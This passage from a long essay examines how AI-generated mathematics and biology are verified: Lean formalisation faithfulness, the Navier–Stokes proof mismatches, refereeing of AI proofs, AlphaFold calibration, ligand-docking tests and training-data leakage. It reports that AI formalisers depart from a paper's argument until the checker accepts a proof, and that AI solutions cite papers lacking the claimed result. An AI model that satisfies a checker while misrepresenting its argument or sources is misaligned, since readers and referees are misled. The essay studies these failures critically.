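One way to catch this is to change a detail that should matter. With four numbers the real claim is false, since no three of 1, 3, 4 and 6 add up to a multiple of 3. But the Lean theorem can be proved just as easily for four numbers, or even for one, so something must be wrong with it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends such perturbation tests as part of a routine for auditing AI-generated results.

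Adding the conditions i ≠ j, j ≠ k and i ≠ k repairs the statement, but the paper may still be wrong. Suppose its written proof is that every number leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so among five numbers three must leave the same remainder, and those three have a sum divisible by 3. The numbers from 1 to 5 refute the middle step, because their remainders are 1, 2, 0, 1 and 2. A correct proof must also cover the case where no remainder occurs three times. In that case all three remainders occur, and numbers with remainders 0, 1 and 2 also add up to a multiple of 3.

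An AI system that tries to formalise the faulty proof will get stuck at the false step and look for another way to prove the theorem. It might have Lean check all 243 combinations of remainders. The theorem would then have a valid formal proof, but the written proof in the paper would still be invalid. A reader who took the Lean certificate as evidence that the paper's proof was correct could reuse the false step in other work.

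Eigner and colleagues call a formal proof statement-faithful if it proves exactly what the paper claims, and argument-faithful if it also follows the paper's reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but someone who wants to learn from the paper needs both.

### Mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid that obeys them can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. The company published a paper and a formal proof in Lean, which establishes that the theorem is true. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* whether the Lean files also confirm the paper. They compared passages of the paper with the Lean files by hand and documented two places where they differ.

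The first concerns an equation solved as a step in the proof. Given a function F on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined), the task is to find a function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. This solution can be less smooth than F, so bounding its first m derivatives requires bounds on more than m derivatives of F. The paper states that m + 4 are enough, but the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it proves a weaker estimate.

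The extra derivative comes from a sum over the points k of a two-dimensional grid. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite because the number of grid points at distance r grows only in proportion to r. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it makes the terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴.

The other mismatch is in a lemma stating that two solutions of the equations must coincide. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in Lean also involves how steeply that difference varies, and comes from a different argument. When Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it described the discrepancy in about three minutes. Confirming the two mismatches by hand was slow, and Bastounis and colleagues expect there are more.

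Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the way AI systems formalise proofs. The system revises its draft until the kernel accepts it. This procedure does not reward staying close to the paper, and where the paper is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other paper, because the Lean files certify the theorem and leave the written lemmas unchecked.

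They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Part of the difficulty is that a definition may not describe anything. For example, "the smallest input on which this program runs forever" describes no number if the program stops on every input, but Lean's usual definition of the smallest member of a set of whole numbers gives 0 when the set is empty. A translator would have to know which case applies, and no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Bastounis and colleagues show that resolving ambiguities in general is even harder than deciding whether programs stop.

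The theorem is about all possible texts, so it isn't a reason to distrust a particular translation. A person can often compare a short statement with its formal version in an afternoon. Eigner and colleagues infer that a human has to stay involved. Humans can't solve undecidable problems either, but the author of a sentence with two readings can at least say which one was meant.

People make mistakes in formal statements too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. Three rounds of AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. The audits also found that the published theorems in another seven papers were false as stated because each lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal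 statements by 2 October and had needed 511 corrections of this kind. A new formal statement that nobody has compared with its source therefore deserves some suspicion, even when its proof is correct.

### The October release

News reports gave different sizes for OpenAI's October release. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), which leaves the 719 manuscripts in 372 families that Eigner and colleagues count. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported more than 350 findings, a rounded count of the problems. Some accounts give 377 results, probably based on the family labels, which run to at least 376 and so must skip some numbers or include later additions.

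Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 top-line results from the 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The share of problems with formal solutions may be different, because many problems have more than one manuscript. The repository included a warning that some of the unformalised results "could have issues".

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the best account of what was in the release. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI described 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By 10 October it had repaired 14 manuscripts, in addition to the three withdrawals. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level. They also note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

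How much this matters depends on the result. A 199-page manuscript proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis was sensational for the six weeks before Alpöge's announcement. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so a mismatch between the statement and the theorem is unlikely. A 62-page manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It had no Lean proof, and it relies on two other new results from the same release. An error in either of those could invalidate the proof, so a referee would have to check three papers.

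Outside audits have covered only a small part of the release. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) had AI systems read 38 of the 372 families, chosen because the problems were famous, and list the new ideas in each. The AI systems recorded a formal proof of the headline result for 19 of the 38, and also found arguments that reproduced earlier work without citing it. Xie was looking for ideas that others could use, so the survey did not include running any Lean files or certifying any proofs. From the survey, Xie took a lemma about circuits of depth three (those with three layers of logic gates) and used it to prove a similar result for every fixed depth from three upwards. This is a small example of people reusing an idea from the release, which is one of the tests of understanding.

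The release contains at least one mismatch between a formal statement and the written one. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, point to a manuscript about a two-dimensional complex, a shape built by gluing triangles together. The Lean version omits the two-dimensional requirement, as OpenAI's notes on the file acknowledge. If a paper's theorem assumes a condition, a Lean theorem without it covers more cases and implies the paper's claim, but if the paper's theorem says that an object satisfying the condition exists, the Lean theorem proves less.

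Qiu and colleagues compiled 197 formal statements to test whether AI models could tell faithful ones from unfaithful ones. The best model was right 83% of the time. They left out repositories from OpenAI and Anthropic because these lack the public edit history that lets outsiders trace how a statement changed.

### What refereeing by experts costs

The First Proof project shows how much work it takes for experts to check AI-generated proofs properly. For its second batch, in June 2026, mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but not published the solutions, so no AI system could have seen them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. They gave the solutions animal names to hide which system had written them.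 Thirty specialists then graded 39 solutions, with at least two referees for each.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning that the referees judged a solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. Seven is the combined total for all four systems. Solutions to two other problems needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

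The referees' comments partly explain why checking is slow. Solutions often covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but gave little detail on the hardest ones, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A referee cannot safely skim such a proof, because the weak point may be a single confident sentence. However, one system solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees.

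Two reports on each of the 719 October manuscripts would come to 1,438. Some of these manuscripts are also close to 200 pages long, while the First Proof solutions were limited to 12. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A specialist would very likely need more than three hours to referee a 200-page proof.

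In a third batch, in October, five systems passed 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of ten new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling these scores with the June results, since both the problems and the grading had changed. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, the system that passed three, had declined to submit anything for five of the ten. First Proof scored each of these as zero, but a journal short of referees may find a system that withholds doubtful proofs more useful than one that submits everything.

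First Proof has accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) objects that some of this money funded research grants for the referees. The systems' names were hidden from the referees, which made it harder for them to favour a donor. The organisers also published the referee reports, so others can dispute the grades.

### The Jacobian counterexample

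Some results hardly need a referee. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a map of complex numbers in two or more dimensions is given by polynomials and can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole. Close to any point, such a map behaves like the matrix of its partial derivatives, and it can be undone there if the determinant of this matrix is not zero. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and it can be undone as a whole by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The exponential function, which is not a polynomial, has a non-zero derivative everywhere in the complex plane, but it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1, so it can't be undone as a whole.

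In the summer of 2026 Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. A patient student can check a counterexample of this kind by hand. The student computes the nine partial derivatives of three polynomials, combines them into the determinant, and checks that the variables cancel to leave a nonzero constant. The student then checks that the map sends two different points to the same place. If it does, the map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that place back to both points. The same example settles every higher dimension, since the map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged.

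Weinreich points out that none of this arithmetic explains why such polynomials exist or how anyone would think of them. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao published a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog, trying to work out where it had come from. He disclosed that the digestion was itself a report of ideas that an AI system had generated while he was writing. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and so is sure of a win or two draws but learns nothing about chess.

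The comparison seems too harsh. People learn most of what they know from explanations somebody else thought of, and an explanation does not get worse because a machine produced it. Its value depends on what readers can do afterwards. The counterexample provides a natural test because it leaves the two-dimensional case open. Someone who understood the counterexample should be able to say whether the same idea could work with two variables, and if not, what goes wrong.

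Weinreich makes a stronger point, that a burst of follow-up work is now weaker evidence that mathematicians have absorbed an idea. Dozens of follow-up papers appeared within a week of the announcement, many of them written with a good deal of help from AI, which may have done work that once required mathematicians to understand the idea themselves.

### Tao's five stages

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, describes problem solving as a pipeline with five stages. Mathematicians used to talk mostly about the first stage, producing a proof, because proofs were scarce and the other stages usually came with a new one. Tao expects AI to make proofs abundant and work to accumulate at the later stages.

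| Stage | What has to happen | Where the work piles up |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone or something finds a proof | This was the slow stage and is now often the fastest |
| Verification | A person or a proof checker confirms it | Proofs arrive faster than anyone checks them |
| Exposition | Someone explains it readably | Verified proofs wait for a clear account |
| Publication | Referees and other mathematicians digest and accept it | Good papers overwhelm volunteer referees |
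| Canonicalization | The result finds its best form and enters the textbooks | Published results are too numerous to absorb |

Most of the October manuscripts without Lean proofs are waiting at the second stage. The Riemann hypothesis passed that stage in a day and is now at the third. The database of Erdős problems also has a backlog of dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Some submitters have said they are not qualified to vouch for the proofs themselves.

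AI can help with exposition, but Tao thinks it can also make a proof too smooth. Human authors tend to show what they found difficult, such as through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. A text that presents every step as equally easy may be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. The First Proof referees sometimes found a worse problem, where the difficult step was missing.

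Tao regards canonicalization as the slowest and most valuable stage, in which mathematicians replace the first proof of a theorem with the right one, connect it to related results and teach it to students. AI systems depend on this work because they learned from theories that earlier generations had organised this way.

Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. The people who produced a proof would then have to explain it themselves instead of leaving that to referees. Applied strictly, the rule would keep the Riemann hypothesis out of the journals for now, although other mathematicians can already rely on it. Journals can require an explanation without delaying the use of a result if the formal proof can go on public record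 as soon as it passes the checkers.

Tao would also like the profession to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining and refereeing. Weinreich doubts that this will work, because checking large numbers of machine-written papers sounds dull. Weinreich expects AI companies to offer to automate the refereeing too.

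## Protein structure prediction and its blind tests

Biologists validate a predicted protein structure by comparing it with the real protein. They have to do this because the prediction is only a list of coordinates for atoms, unlike a mathematical proof, which contains the reasons for its conclusion and can be checked on its own by a referee or a proof assistant's kernel. Biologists have run a public contest to test predictions this way since 1994, and its results show how far they can trust an AI system whose reasoning they can't follow.

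### The prediction problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue, and a typical protein has a few hundred. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does, such as which molecules fit into its pockets. Reading a protein's sequence of residues from DNA is cheap, but finding its shape requires an experiment, usually X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy, which can take months. The prediction problem is to work out the shape from the sequence.

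Evolution provides clues to a protein's shape. Suppose that a positively charged residue at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 75. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the second. Across thousands of related proteins, positions 20 and 75 will then tend to change together, and a program can infer that they are close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, takes an alignment of related sequences as part of its input. It learned how sequences correspond to shapes by training on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. A program can therefore predict a protein's shape without calculating the forces that hold it together.

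### How CASP hides the answers

The contest is called CASP, short for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, and takes place every two years. It is a blind test, so the organisers hide the answers from those making the predictions. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have solved or will soon solve but have not yet published. The organisers release the sequences, and research groups submit predicted structures before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. According to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), assessors may not compete in the parts of the contest they judge.

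The usual score for a single protein is GDT, the global distance test. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and finds the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. The score is the mean of these four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart. If 60% of the residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 92% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 98)/4 = 82.5.

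An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), is the square root of the average squared error across residues. Suppose 98 of a protein's 100 residues are exactly right and a loose tail of two residues is 50 Å out of place. The RMSD is √(2 × 50²/100), or about 7 Å, which suggests a poor prediction, while the GDT score is 98. GDT is more sensible here, but it would give the same score if the tail were only 9 Å out of place. It also measures only the main chain and ignores the side chains that branch off it, which often carry out the protein's chemical functions.

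### From AlphaFold 2 to CASP17

AlphaFold 2 entered CASP in 2020, and the median score for the best prediction of each target rose above 90. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, conclude that AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins, often matching the accuracy of experiments. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out by then. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, think the predictions have reached the limit set by uncertainty in the experiments. For three of the 2024 targets, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest improvements to the experimental structures.

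The 2024 contest, CASP16, had 101 targets and more than 128,000 submissions. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that, for single proteins, at least one group predicted the overall fold of every target correctly. The main remaining difficulty was large size. The best score was below 90 for 21 of the evaluated proteins or parts of proteins, and 18 of these came from targets with at least 500 residues.

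Protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, are harder to predict than single chains. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Antibodies attached to their targets are especially hard to predict, probably because the sequences hold no evolutionary record of which residues touch across the boundary. The group that did best on them combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based program, but still scored poorly on three of eight such complexes. Neural networks did no better than traditional methods on RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into shapes. Both did badly unless somebody had already solved a similar structure.

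The organisers designed CASP17, held in 2026, around these weaknesses. CASP listed 269 registered groups midway through the season, and the results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects from their structures. Mao and Yang give rankings but no accuracy scores. A group could come first on immune complexes and still get many of them wrong, so the rankings don't show whether predictions have improved since 2024.

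### AlphaFold's confidence scores

DeepMind has released predicted structures for about 200 million protein sequences. In May 2026 another program, ESMFold2, vastly enlarged the collection with its own atlas (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). Experimenters will never test most of these predictions, so biologists depend on the programs' own estimates of how wrong the predictions might be.

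AlphaFold gives every residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts the residue's score on the local distance difference test (LDDT). LDDT measures how well the distances between a residue and the atoms around it match those in the experimental structure. A pLDDT above 90 indicates very high confidence, and one below 70 indicates low confidence.

A predicted structure can have high pLDDT throughout and still have its parts in the wrong places. If a protein has two rigid domains joined by a flexible linker, the distances within each domain may be right even if the domains point in the wrong directions. AlphaFold therefore also reports a predicted aligned error for each pair of residues, A and B. This estimates how far B would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned at A. If the error is 1 Å within each domain and 25 Å between them, the shape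 of each domain is probably right, but the predicted arrangement of the two should not be relied on.

These scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence agrees with how often the system is right. To test this, researchers group residues by pLDDT and measure the actual LDDT in each group once an experiment has revealed the structure. Residues with a predicted score of 80 should have actual scores that average about 80. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) reports DeepMind's finding that pLDDT was as likely to be too low as too high and had a correlation of 0.76 with actual LDDT. Squaring that correlation shows that pLDDT accounts for roughly 58% of the variation in accuracy, so it predicts the average accuracy of a group of residues much better than the accuracy of any one residue.

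CASP16 tested AlphaFold's confidence scores in another way. A group called MassiveFold supplied about 8,040 AlphaFold structures for each of many targets, and competitors tried to pick the most accurate. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that, for single proteins, the structure with the highest AlphaFold confidence score was typically only 0.02 less accurate than the best one available, on an LDDT scale from 0 to 1. The best independent methods picked structures that were about 0.05 less accurate than the best available.

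A system that can predict protein structures can't necessarily judge its own predictions. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), general-purpose coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

Scores for the boundary between two proteins are not probabilities. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert them to probabilities with isotonic calibration. This method uses complexes with known structures to fit a curve that links each score to the share of predictions that pass a quality threshold. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises. A biologist can then read a score as, say, a 70% chance that the predicted boundary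 meets the threshold, provided the new complex resembles those used to fit the curve.

### Comparing predictions with electron-density maps

Crystallographers measure how a crystal scatters X-rays, calculate a map of where its electrons are concentrated, and build a model of the atoms to fit the map. They deposit this model in the Protein Data Bank. The model may contain mistakes, so comparing a prediction with the map is a more direct test than comparing it with the model.

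Terwilliger and colleagues made this comparison for 102 proteins, using maps they calculated without the deposited models. They started the maps from AlphaFold predictions, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, against 0.86 for the deposited models. Some predictions were slightly warped or had whole sections in the wrong position. Terwilliger and colleagues corrected for this by bending each prediction smoothly towards the deposited model, but the average correlation rose only to 0.67.

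They also measured how far each residue was from its position in the deposited model. For comparison, they used pairs of structures of the same protein crystallised in two different ways, because proteins are flexible.

| Residues compared | Median difference | Share more than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Predicted, pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Predicted, pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
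| Predicted, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The errors rise steadily as the confidence score falls, as intended. But even among the most confident predictions, one residue in ten was off by more than 2 Å, twice the rate between two crystals of the same protein. An error of that size could mislead someone fitting a drug into a pocket, though it hardly matters for comparing distant evolutionary relatives.

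Side chains were less reliable. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of AlphaFold's side chains were in a clearly different position from the deposited model, including 7% that were incompatible with the maps. In pairs of crystals, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on the residues that matter most to biologists. Of the 733 residues named in publications about the 102 proteins, 53 (7%) had predicted side chains that were incompatible with the maps.

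These results were consistent with DeepMind's own tests, which had indicated side-chain errors at about this rate. The sample was also relatively easy, since 86% of its residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. Terwilliger and colleagues found that only 0.2% of the predicted side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the deposited models. A predicted structure can therefore look typical and still be wrong where the real protein has an unusual shape.

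Crystallographers already follow the recommendation to treat predictions as hypotheses. An X-ray detector records the brightness of each diffraction spot but not its phase, which is also needed to calculate a map of the molecule's electron density. A sufficiently accurate starting model can supply the missing phases. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which AlphaFold's prediction worked as a starting model after every model derived from known structures had failed. Crystallographers can still use their measurements to check the prediction for mistakes, but most users of the 200 million predictions have no such measurements.

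### Accurate scores for impossible molecules

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule (a ligand) sits in a protein's pocket, which is called its pose. Biologists usually count a predicted pose as correct if its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the experimental pose is no more than 2 Å. But a prediction that meets this standard can still describe a molecule that could not exist.

*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) describes a set of checks for such cases. Bond lengths must be within about 25% of their normal limits, and certain rings of atoms must be flat to within 0.25 Å. After the ligand's volume is shrunk slightly, no more than 7.5% of it may overlap with the protein. The ligand must also have a plausible energy and the same chemical bonds as the input molecule.

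Buttenschoen and colleagues applied the checks to five neural networks and two traditional programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina. On a familiar set of 85 ligands, the network DiffDock appeared to do best, with 72% of its poses within 2 Å, against 67% for Gold. When poses also had to pass the checks, DiffDock fell to 47% and Gold only to 64%. Another network, TankBind, fell from 59% to 6%. The distance score did not measure everything that people mean by a correct pose.

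The networks did much worse on 308 newer complexes that were not in any of their training data. Only 12% of DiffDock's poses were both close and plausible, compared with 55% for Gold and 58% for AutoDock Vina. Buttenschoen and colleagues repaired many of the networks' poses by using a physics program to move the ligand's atoms and reduce their energy. They inferred that the networks were missing some physics that the older programs included.

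Developers have since improved on these results. AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, which predicts the protein and the ligand together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, report that it placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å on the updated PoseBusters set, against 38% for DiffDock. Given the location of the pocket, AlphaFold 3 reached more than 93% and AutoDock Vina about 60%. *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows* notes that Boltz-1x, a newer version of another co-folding model, also produces more plausible molecules. So the 2023 criticisms don't describe today's best models, but a model could reach such scores either by learning physics or by recalling similar complexes.

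### Destroying the binding site

Masters and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by altering proteins so that the ligand should no longer bind. They began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. All four models they tested could place ATP in the normal enzyme, and AlphaFold 3 placed it to within 0.2 Å.

Masters and colleagues then replaced the 11 residues that touch ATP. When they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that hold ATP in place, all four models put ATP in essentially the same place as before. When they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket, some models shifted ATP, but two left it entirely within the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. When they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity, the models still placed ATP in its original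 site.

Masters and colleagues ran physics simulations of the normal and altered complexes to measure how often ATP stayed bound. It stayed bound 61% of the time in the normal enzyme and never in the phenylalanine version or the version with dissimilar residues. In the glycine version it stayed bound 42% of the time, because it could still bind to the main chain. The models' prediction for the glycine version is therefore more reasonable than it first looks, and the other two tests are stronger evidence against the models.

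Masters and colleagues found the same problem more widely when they made the same changes in 285 complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. With each change, AlphaFold 3 kept the ligand in the same pose in more than half of the complexes it had originally got right. The confidence score was little help in spotting this. Among complexes with scores above 80, the ligand was still in its original pose in 42% to 52%, compared with 78% before the changes.

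Masters and colleagues suspect that the models left ATP in the altered pockets because of the evolutionary information they receive. A protein with 11 altered residues is still most similar to the same relatives, so a database search gives the model nearly the same alignment. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that Chai-1, one of the four models, does not depend heavily on alignments. But Chai-1 also left ATP in the altered pockets.

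Another possible explanation is the training data. The Protein Data Bank records complexes that formed, so it gives models few examples of molecules that failed to bind. Co-folding models always place the ligand somewhere and have no output for a ligand that does not bind. They could still have moved ATP to another part of the surface or given the pose low confidence.

A gentler test had mixed results. Masters and colleagues took a protein that binds glucose and added small methyl groups to the sugar one at a time, which weakens the binding. In their simulations, the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and only 6% with two. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out of the binding pocket gradually as they added more groups. Chai-1 placed it outside the pocket after the first. Masters and colleagues count this in Chai-1's favour, although their simulations suggest that the sugar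 should usually still be bound at that point.

Predictions for proteins without ligands show a similar pattern. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that predicted structures stayed the same after mutations that should have changed them, and that confidence scores did not reliably indicate these errors.

### Similarity to the training data

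A test can use complexes published after a model's training ended and still include near-copies of older ones. This is a form of leakage, which occurs when a model has already been exposed to a test's answers or strong hints of them. Leakage also complicates tests of AI-generated hypotheses. Buttenschoen and colleagues argued in 2023 that relying on publication dates was not enough and that developers should report how similar their test proteins were to the training set.

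Peter Škrinjar and three colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure the effect. It contains 2,600 complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training data cutoff for the models tested. For each complex, they calculated how closely the ligand's pose and its pocket resembled the nearest case in the training data. The published study, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found a clear correlation between this similarity and the accuracy of all four models, including AlphaFold 3.

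The mix of cases in a test can hide this. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page divides a subset of 2,073 complexes by similarity on a scale from 0 to 100. The most similar group (80 to 100) has 477 complexes, and the least similar (0 to 20) has only 76. About 71% of the complexes have a similarity above 50. A hypothetical model that got 80% of these right and 20% of the others would score 63% overall, which gives little idea of how it would perform on a new kind of drug.

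The correlation would not demonstrate recall if unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, but the results of *PoseBusters* count against that explanation. The two traditional programs did about equally well on proteins that resembled the networks' training data and those that did not, while the networks did worse on the unfamiliar ones. However, those networks were from 2023, and the comparison might come out differently for AlphaFold 3.

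The best evidence on the other side is *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, which tested three co-folding models on new structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 put 92% of the ligands in the right area, compared with 80% for a traditional program, and the co-folding models could find accurate poses even for ligands unlike any in their training data. In an earlier version of the study, each of the three models placed more than half of the ligands within 2 Å of their actual positions.

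These models had evidently learned something that applies to new molecules. But all the ligands bind to the same protein, so the study cannot show whether the models would do as well with an unfamiliar pocket. The study's reviewers at the journal *eLife* were intrigued that a model could get the ligand right while getting the protein's shape wrong. They also noted that the traditional program was better at picking out promising molecules from a large collection. Predicting a good pose for a molecule that binds is a different task from recognising one that doesn't, which the models had failed to do with the altered enzymes.

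Tests with peptides, short chains of amino acids, agree with Runs N' Poses. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found that every co-folding model it tested did substantially worse on complexes chosen to differ from the model's training data. HADDOCK, a traditional program, produced a high-quality first answer for 73.7% of these complexes, but it had the considerable advantage of being given the protein already in its bound shape.

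### Trusting a structure without an explanation

A biologist who wants to know the shape of an ordinary single protein can reasonably rely on a confident AlphaFold prediction, and can test any important detail with an experiment. The blind tests and the density maps justify this reliance, even though nobody can fully explain how the network turns a sequence into a shape.

The missing explanation matters when people use the models beyond the conditions of the tests. *AlphaInterp* points out that many tools for designing proteins and drugs build on AlphaFold. If the network has learned the physical principles that connect sequence to structure, these tools have a sound basis for work on new molecules. If it mostly matches patterns from its training data, the tools may fail on the molecules that designers most want to make. Researchers are now examining the network's internal features to find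 out which is closer to the truth.

Even a full account of how AlphaFold works might not explain how a real protein folds, because AlphaFold outputs only the finished shape and not the route the chain takes to reach it. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 residues could take three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, arrangements. Trying a trillion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe, but many proteins fold in less than a second.

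Many proteins also switch between several shapes as they work. CASP16 had ten targets with more than one shape, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the participating groups accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one of them.

Knowing the correct structure is also not enough to predict how strongly a drug will bind. When the CASP16 groups tried to rank ligands by binding strength, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.42 with the measured order, where guessing would give 0. Ignoring ties, this means they put about 71% of pairs in the right order. The organisers then gave the groups the experimental structures, so they no longer had to predict the poses, but the rankings did not improve.

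## Biological hypotheses proposed by AI agents

Researchers can check a predicted protein shape against a crystal structure. A hypothesis about why a gene spreads or what makes a liver scar is harder to check, because someone has to design and run an experiment that would turn out differently if the hypothesis were false. AI agents now produce such hypotheses in large numbers, and Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that an abundance of untested hypotheses could hold science back.

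### The Penadés test

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. Penadés was interested in pieces of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs). They sit in a bacterium's chromosome and carry the genes for a head but not for a tail, so they have to take tails from phages.

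Biologists had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in quite different species. This was puzzling, because a tail from a phage in the same cell should attach only to that bacterium and its close relatives. Penadés's group took most of a decade to work out how the elements spread. They found that the heads can leave the cell without tails and then join with tails from phages that infect other species. The tail determines which species the element can enter next.

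In 2024, before publishing this, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google. Co-Scientist directs a group of subagents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and try again. Penadés supplied a page of background and two papers, and asked how the same elements come to be in so many species. Within two days he had five research directions, in this order:

1. the heads combine with tails from a wide range of phages;
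2. the elements can insert themselves into the DNA of many species;
3. they enter cells by routes that do not depend on the usual receptors;
4. particular helper phages or environmental conditions assist them;
5. they move in some other way, such as by direct contact between cells.

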